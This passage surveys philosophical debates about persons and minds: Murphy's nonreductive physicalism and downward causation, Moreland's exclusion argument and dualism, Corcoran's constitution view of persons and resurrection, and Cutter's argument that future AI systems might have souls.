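Murphy's view requires mental events to affect what the brain does. She calls this downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts. Jones and LaRock describe an example from her 2007 book with Warren Brown. A foraging ant returns to the nest when it meets more than a certain number of other ants per minute. That number depends on the density of foragers, which is a feature of the colony and not of any single ant. So the colony constrains the ant without pushing it. Murphy rejects the idea that wholes push and pull their parts, which she thinks might require "spooky" new entities. On her view, lower-level processes leave several outcomes open, and the larger system selects among them.

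Moreland (2013), in *Mental vs. Top-down Causation*, objects that such cases are not top-down causation. A colony is a wider pattern of ants, so it influences an ant from the outside in. He calls such features structural because they consist in the arrangement of the parts. An emergent property, by contrast, would be a simple, new property that the parts produce but do not constitute. He thinks that consciousness is emergent if it belongs to the physical hierarchy at all, and he concludes that no number of examples like the ant colony could show that consciousness can affect a neuron.

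A commentator with a background in physics, who spoke after Moreland, doubted that the distinction is so sharp. He found it odd to say that liquidity is just a complicated arrangement of atomic properties, since people understood what liquidity is long before they knew about atoms. He also imagined a surface that reflects red light although none of its atoms does so alone. If a detector responded to the light by knocking atoms out of the surface, the whole would have affected its parts through ordinary physics. But he agreed with Moreland that such cases do not help us understand consciousness.

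Moreland then argues that emergent mental properties could have no effects either. He adapts an argument by Timothy O'Connor and a co-author named Churchill, who drew in turn on the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Let M be a mental property, P the physical property it depends on, and M\* and P\* a similar pair a moment later. Moreland assumes that to cause something is to produce it by exercising a power. In outline, the argument is:

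1. P brings about M, and P\* brings about M\*.
2. The physical events form a causal chain, so P produces P\*.
3. If M makes a difference of its own, it produces either M\* directly or P\*.
4. M does not produce M\* directly, because M\* exists only on account of P\*.
5. M does not produce P\*, because P has already done so, and it is not plausible that bodily events regularly have two separate producers.
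6. So M makes no difference of its own.

Kim illustrates the idea with images in a mirror. Each image of a moving object seems to cause the next, but fresh light produces each one, and no image affects the one after it.

Moreland says that his version of the argument does not rely on causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. But step 5 requires P to be sufficient for P\*. Someone who thinks that P produces P\* only with M's help can reject step 5, so the argument seems to bring back something close to closure.

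Murphy cannot easily take that way out, because she does not want minds to intervene in the physical chain. She would instead object to the first step, on the grounds that P alone does not determine which mental property is present, just as the light alone does not determine the message. This is her best answer, but she weakens it in a note by granting that moral properties could not differ between two worlds that were alike in every nonmoral respect, which she calls "true but uninteresting". If the same holds for minds, Moreland can let P stand for the whole physical situation, including the brain's surroundings and history, and repeat the argument.

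In *Nancey Murphy's Nonreductive Physicalism*, another critic, Bielfeldt, makes a related distinction between causal relevance and causal efficacy. The agreement about Mondays is relevant to whether Murphy's friend comes over, since she would behave differently without it. But it doesn't follow that the message has any power beyond that of the light, the friend's brain and everything else physical involved.

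Moreland's use of Lowe somewhat helps Murphy here. If a player's intention can explain why all the balls went in, even though physical causes suffice for each ball, then a reason can explain why someone's neurons fired in the pattern that raised her arm. Moreland might answer that explaining an event is not the same as producing it, but he then has to say what the player's intention produces.

His own solution is substance dualism, though he left the argument for it to another occasion. On this view, the brain does not produce the soul afresh at every moment, so the soul could begin a new chain of events. It could do so only if the physical causes in the brain are sometimes insufficient, which Moreland is willing to accept. His dualism therefore implies something about neurons that many physicalists deny and that a sufficiently detailed study of the brain might reveal. Dualism and physicalism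 may be equivalent as accounts of why empathy depends on certain cells, but probably not as accounts of what happens when someone makes a free choice.

Moreland and Murphy also disagree about what a free choice is. Moreland believes in libertarian freedom, the power to start an action that earlier events did not determine. Murphy wrote in 1999 that explaining actions by reasons is compatible with determinism among the neurons. According to Jones and LaRock, she and Brown later held that people are free when they act on considered principles without undue social or biological interference, whether or not the lowest-level causes are deterministic. So ruling out libertarian freedom is not an objection to her view. The exclusion argument threatens it more seriously, because even her less demanding kind of freedom requires that people's reasons affect what they do.

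### Is physicalism the more fruitful theory?

Since evidence cannot refute dualism, Murphy proposes to judge physicalism as scientists judge a research programme, an idea she takes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A programme has a "hard core", often a metaphysical thesis that no single experiment tests, and a plan for extending it to new phenomena. Atomism was once such a core. Murphy's core is nonreductive physicalism, and her plan is to explain in physical terms everything that people used to attribute to the soul. As these explanations accumulate, they support the core without proving it.

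Her examples are more specific than the general claim that the mind depends on the brain. Antonio Damasio studied patients with localized brain damage who could no longer feel pleasure and made poor everyday decisions, which suggests that emotion contributes to practical reasoning. Paul Churchland proposed that people learn morality largely by refining prototypes rather than by learning rules, as when a child learns to tell lying from kidding.

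Moreland replies that we should judge a theory by the virtues relevant to it, and that predicting laboratory results has little relevance to dualism. He compares the successes of physicalism to an anomaly in chemistry. From 1869 to 1933 chemists knew that hydrogen bromide sometimes broke a rule about how such compounds react, but they kept the rule because the evidence for it was strong, and they eventually found an explanation. Moreland admits that enough anomalies of different kinds would have overturned the chemical theory, but he denies that any number could overturn dualism, because evidence of this kind has so little weight against it. This protects dualism, but Murphy can fairly say that science cannot support a theory if no scientific result could count against it.

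Moreland has a better reply in his paper on the soul and science. Since he too thinks that an embodied soul needs a working brain, his dualism can guide the same research, and the results do not favour physicalism. The case of Damasio's patients, for example, gives no reason to think that an embodied soul would have reasoned well with the same injury. Dualists and physicalists can both make the assumption that has been fruitful in this research, which is that mental capacities depend on conditions in the brain.

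Murphy's evidence also fails to distinguish her view from the reductive materialism she rejects, as she partly acknowledges. Clayton (1999), who shares her enthusiasm for research programmes, raises this problem in *Shaping the Field of Theology and Science*. If the universe is entirely physical, he asks, shouldn't we expect its spiritual-seeming properties to receive an adequate physical explanation in the end? Her programme may become harder to keep nonreductive as it succeeds.

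Still, physicalism has a modest advantage in fruitfulness. Moreland concedes that dualists have produced few successful predictions. He blames this partly on a rule in psychology and neuroscience that excludes irreducible mental states from explanations. That rule may explain the shortage, but dualists still need successful predictions.

Jones and LaRock meet Murphy's challenge more directly than Moreland does, by disputing the explanations themselves. Murphy treats the mind as information processing, but they say that information is public and abstract, whereas the way a pain feels is private and concrete. They add that the brain's circuits for colour and taste don't differ enough to explain why seeing red is so unlike tasting salt. Murphy and Brown suggested that neurons bind experiences together by firing in synchrony. Against this, Jones and LaRock cite studies in which colour and shape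 circuits did not fire in synchrony during perception, and others that found synchrony during seizures and under anaesthesia.

Jones and LaRock also point to a concession in Murphy and Brown's 2007 book, where Murphy and Brown held that the contrast between red and green helps an animal tell things apart, but that the redness of red has no effects of its own. Jones and LaRock infer that redness must be nonphysical, since a physical quality would interact with the brain. That inference is open to question, but Murphy has still accepted that the felt quality of colour has no effects, and Moreland's exclusion argument is that her physicalism implies the same about all of mental life.

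In place of Murphy's view they develop Lowe's dualism, on which a person is a simple subject distinct from the body but has a shape and location through having a body. They add that this subject emerges from the brain and unites what separate brain areas process. They suggest, among other possibilities, that it does so as a "formal cause", an idea they trace to Aristotle. But they had objected to Murphy that abstract information could not move matter, and had compared her difficulty to the one Plato and Aristotle faced in explaining how forms affect matter. They propose to test the suggestion partly with magnetic brain stimulation and anaesthetics. A physicalist who thinks the brain does the uniting would also expect these to disrupt it.

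## Kevin Corcoran's constitution view and whether an artifact could be a person

Murphy takes a person to be a physical organism. Kevin Corcoran agrees that people are wholly physical but denies that anyone is identical to her organism. He also rejects Merricks's idea that a person's body could have existed without being physical. He finds it absurd that a body weighing 130 pounds might not have been extended in space at all, and sees no independent reason to believe it.

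Corcoran's alternative, which he takes from Lynne Rudder Baker, compares a person and her body to a statue and its clay. A sledgehammer could destroy the statue but not the clay. The statue could survive losing its nose, but that exact mass of clay could not. Since each can survive something the other cannot, Corcoran concludes that they are two things, although they occupy the same place and consist of the same atoms. He says the clay *constitutes* the statue.

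Corcoran holds that a person, "human or otherwise", must at least be capable of having beliefs, desires and intentions and of thinking of itself in the first person. An organism can exist without these capacities. If an accident destroyed someone's capacity for thought but left her brainstem working, Corcoran thinks that her organism would survive but she probably would not. This puts him closer to Wennberg than to Moreland on permanently unconscious patients.

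Critics object that the view produces too many thinkers. The person and the organism share every atom, so if one thinks, the other apparently should too. Corcoran holds that only the person thinks and does not regard the objection as a serious threat. But he then has to say that two things with the same atoms in the same arrangement can differ in whether they think, which many physicalists would deny.

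### Survival and resurrection

People gain and lose cells throughout their lives. Corcoran agrees with Moreland that a mass of cells could not survive this, because a mass is just the sum of its parts. But he says an organism is not a mass and lasts as long as the same life continues. Following Locke and van Inwagen, he thinks of a life as a biological event that maintains itself.

Corcoran requires the earlier stages of a body to cause the later ones in the way that keeps a life going. He calls this immanent causation, which roughly means causation that stays within one thing. An unbroken path through space and time is not enough for the same life to continue, because God could annihilate a body and put an exact duplicate in its place at the same instant. Nobody would notice, but the second body would be a replacement, because the first did nothing to bring it about.

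Corcoran then adapts a proposal by the philosopher Dean Zimmerman to explain resurrection. Just before death, God makes the body's particles divide into two sets of successors. One set becomes the corpse. The other carries on the same life, in heaven or in an intermediate state, and the person survives if this body can still support first-person thought. Because the corpse is real, God deceives nobody, whereas he would if he left a replica in its place, as in van Inwagen's account. Baker's version of the constitution view does not need this explanation, because it does not require the old body to survive. In an opening statement published by Biola University, she summarizes her position as "same person, different body, no soul".

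But both sets of successors might have gone on living. In *Got to Have Soul*, Baltimore (2006) imagines this happening to a body he calls Etta. The two new bodies would have an equal claim to be Etta, but two distinct bodies could not both be her, so neither would be. Yet the first body is just as it would have been if the second had become a corpse. Etta's survival would therefore depend on what happens to the second body, even though the second never affects the first.

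Corcoran acknowledged this problem in 1998 and pointed out that it also arises for anyone who thinks a person could survive the transplant of one brain hemisphere but not of both. Baltimore discusses two further replies. In the first, Corcoran suggests that God exists necessarily and essentially wills the good of his human creatures, so he would never let both bodies live. That might explain why both bodies never survive, but not why a second living body would end Etta's existence. In the second, Corcoran suggests that immanent causation by its nature cannot branch, though he concedes, "I cannot say what ingredient in immanent causation accounts for this."

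### Moreland's reply to Corcoran

Moreland doubts that immanent causation can keep a body the same even in ordinary life. He answers Corcoran by name in *Why Mereological Essentialism Applies to Mereological Aggregates* (2023), though the reply takes up only about a page of an article aimed mainly at scientific naturalists. That part of the article and a section of *The Substance of Consciousness*, by Rickabaugh and Moreland, are both titled "Immanent Causation to the Rescue?"

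The article uses the example of a car to defend Moreland's view that an aggregate has its parts essentially. The car's general structure may stay the same when a mechanic replaces some parts, but another car can share that structure, so it cannot be what makes this car the one it is. This car's own instance of the structure consists of particular relations between particular parts, so it changes when the parts change. Moreland concludes that nothing makes the later car strictly the same as the earlier one.

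In the Mind Matters News interview *Which Theory of Mind Best Explains Reality?*, he applies this to people and adds an argument about reasoning. Someone thinks "If it is raining, the ground is wet," then "It is raining," and then "The ground is wet." If a different momentary self had each thought, nobody would have drawn the conclusion.

Corcoran can accept all of this about reasoning, because he too believes that one person lasts through the whole inference. He denies that an organism is an aggregate in the sense Moreland's argument requires. An organism may well have separable parts, but to show that it cannot change them, Moreland needs the further principle that an aggregate could not exist without the very parts it has. That principle comes close to stating the conclusion. Corcoran can say that an organism needs suitable parts but not those particular ones.

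Moreland replies that anyone who rejects his principle must give a better account of what keeps the whole the same. Corcoran's account is immanent causation, and Moreland has three objections to it. He first imagines a world just like ours except that God directly causes everything and created things cause nothing. He says people would still persist there, so they do not need immanent causation to persist. Corcoran could answer that God would be continually replacing bodies in such a world. It isn't obvious that persons would persist there unless we already believe that persons are not bodies.

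The second objection is that the account is circular. Causation counts as immanent only if it begins and ends in the same thing, so immanent causation cannot explain what makes something the same thing over time. Corcoran's 1998 paper partly answers this by describing the causal links as holding between earlier and later sets of particles. Perhaps someone could specify the right kind of link without mentioning the organism's identity. But then two bodies could satisfy the specification, as Etta's successors do.

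Moreland's third objection is that Corcoran confuses what causes a thing to go on existing with what makes a later thing identical to an earlier one. Baltimore's example supports this objection. If both of Etta's successors live, we know what caused each of them to exist, but neither is Etta.

These objections show that Corcoran has not explained what makes a body the same over time, but not that a body cannot stay the same. Corcoran might reply that a body's identity over time has no further explanation. Moreland allows this only for simple things, as he told Merricks, so both sides may accept unexplained identity but disagree about which things can have it.

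### Leidenhag's objections

Other critics ask how a physical thing could have a mind. Leidenhag (2017), in *Christian Materialism and the Quest for Human Personhood*, argues that Corcoran must take mental states to supervene on physical ones, and that saying so asserts a dependence without explaining it. Corcoran would probably answer that constitution is a theory of what persons are, not of how consciousness arises. He has also denied that persons supervene on their bodies. Neither point supplies the missing explanation, and Corcoran (2020), in *Persons, Bodies and Consciousness, Oh My!!!*, calls his own suggestion about how consciousness fits into a physical world "hand wavy".

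Leidenhag next argues that Corcoran is committed to irreducible mental properties, which would have to be basic features of reality. He thinks this leads away from materialism and towards panpsychism. Corcoran can reply that he calls an object physical because of what it is made of, and that a thing made wholly of physical particles may have mental properties. Leidenhag supports his charge by noting that, on Corcoran's view, a body can outlast its mental life. But the body in Corcoran's example has suffered severe brain damage, so its survival does not show that a body in the same physical state as before the damage could lack a mind.

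Corcoran has more difficulty with mental causation. Leidenhag argues, as Moreland does against Murphy, that physical causes leave nothing for beliefs and desires to cause. Corcoran could reply that a person is physical, so when she acts, a physical thing acts, but this doesn't explain what her beliefs contribute. Leidenhag goes too far, though, when he infers that mental states without effects would not be real.

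Leidenhag's last objection is theological. Corcoran says that people image God when they care for creation and live in loving relationships. Leidenhag asks what this implies about autistic people who find social communication difficult, and whether some people would bear God's image more than others. Corcoran could distinguish the calling, which everyone has, from how well anyone fulfils it. Leidenhag allows that Corcoran may have some such answer, but adds that loving and caring still require mental capacities, which brings back his earlier objections.

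Corcoran has his own argument against dualism, based on blindsight. Patients with this condition say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point accurately to a spot of light there. He thinks that if experience belonged to a soul, it would not depend so closely on particular neural structures. Leidenhag answers that dualists who stress embodiment expect this dependence. Moreland's reasoning about empathy also applies here.

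### Machines as persons

Corcoran requires a biological body only of human persons, so a machine that could think of itself in the first person would meet his definition of a person. But in his 2020 paper, he says that computers, like car engines, experience nothing. A computer processes information, as a brain does, but there is nothing it is like for it to taste a strawberry or hear a Mozart concerto. He adds that we too could have been elaborate machines without experience. So he does not think that being physical, or even processing information, is enough to make something a person. He only sketches how physical things come to be conscious, so he has little basis for saying that no machine could ever be conscious.

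Moreland's principles imply more firmly that a computer could not itself become a subject just by becoming more complex. He thinks that the parts of an aggregate such as a car work together only by acting on one another, and that any purpose in their activity comes from an observer. His argument from the unity of consciousness implies that no aggregate can be a subject. Adding parts would not help, since he says it makes no difference whether a pile of boards has five parts or trillions.

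*The Substance of Consciousness* includes artificial intelligence among its applied research projects for dualists. The philosopher Mihretu Guta discusses the book's relevance to conscious computers in *Some Reflections on Rickabaugh and Moreland's The Substance of Consciousness*. But Moreland's argument about aggregates still leaves dualists to ask whether a soul could be joined to a machine. He does not think that physical parts make a human body a subject either. In his view, a human being thinks because she is a soul.

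### Cutter's case for machines with souls

In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Brian Cutter argues that dualists should take this possibility seriously. He assumes that human beings have souls and that people will eventually build an AI with human-level abilities and an internal organization broadly like that of a human brain. On those assumptions, he thinks we should give a probability above about 0.25 to the claim that some future AI systems will have souls, though he does not think we should be confident of it.

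Cutter uses "ensoulment" to mean a union involving direct causal connections between a soul and a physical system. Programmers would not have to create the soul. Many dualists think God creates each human soul when parents produce the right physical conditions, and he could do the same for a machine. Alan Turing made this point in 1950, when he wrote of providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

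Cutter's first argument compares AI with aliens. Suppose we met creatures made of green goo that used language, made art and had governments, and whose nervous systems worked roughly like ours. If we have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that they do too. An AI could resemble us in the same ways. To treat the two cases differently, a dualist must find something a soul requires that we and the aliens have but the AI lacks. It cannot be our chemistry, which the aliens lack, or our functional organization, which the AI shares.

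Moreland would probably say that the difference is being a true substance. Cutter considers this reply, citing Moreland and Rae's account of substance, and asks what would convince us that an alien's body is a substance and not an aggregate. We would presumably point to its intelligent behaviour, the way its parts work together, and its coherent development. An AI might show all of these, so even if only true substances have souls, we can't assume that no AI will be a true substance.

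A dualist might instead say that people make AI systems, whereas organisms develop naturally. Cutter answers that if scientists assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule in a laboratory and brought it to term, it would very plausibly have a soul, at least by some stage of its development. Some Aristotelians would say that once it has a soul, it is an organism and no longer an artifact. But then an AI with a soul might not be an artifact either.

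The embryo suggests that an artificial origin does not prevent ensoulment, but origin may still affect how strong our evidence is. If designers build a machine to behave like a human being, we should expect humanlike behaviour whether or not it has a soul. No one designed the aliens to behave this way. This difference weakens the analogy between them and the machine, though perhaps not enough to dismiss the hypothesis that the machine has a soul.

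Cutter's second argument is that a physical system receives a soul whenever it is fit to have one. A human body is fit because its senses can supply a soul with detailed information, its brain can store memories and help with reasoning, and its behaviour can express complicated thoughts. A rock is unfit because it can do none of this. Cutter quotes Moreland making a similar point about why God created bodies, which is that the complexity of a consciousness "would be wasted" if its body were too simple. Since a machine could have all these abilities, Cutter concludes that it could be fit for a soul. He admits that the link between fitness and ensoulment is speculative. Moreland can agree that a soul needs a suitable body and still deny that every such body receives one.

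Moreland has a better objection based on free will. Engineers design digital computers so that small random events do not change the computers' behavior. If a soul must have libertarian freedom, it may be unable to act through such a machine. Cutter replies that the soul might have a lesser kind of agency, or that future computers might be less deterministic. Moreland could reject the first suggestion, but the second would meet his requirement.

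Cutter also proposes a test in which researchers run the same program on two computers in the same physical state and give them the same inputs. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that the computers have souls, is certain that soulless computers would give matching outputs, and thinks the outputs of computers with souls would differ half the time. If the outputs match, her probability that the computers have souls should fall to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or one third. If the outputs differ, she should be certain that the computers have souls. Researchers would first have to rule out hardware faults, and the result would mean little to a dualist who thinks souls act in predictable ways.

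Cutter thinks that if machines had souls, they would plausibly have significant moral status, and there would be a real answer to which of two copies, if either, was the original. Dualism alone does not settle whether machines could have souls. Physicalism also does not imply that a machine could be a person, since a physicalist may hold, as Corcoran does, that a machine can process information without experiencing anything.
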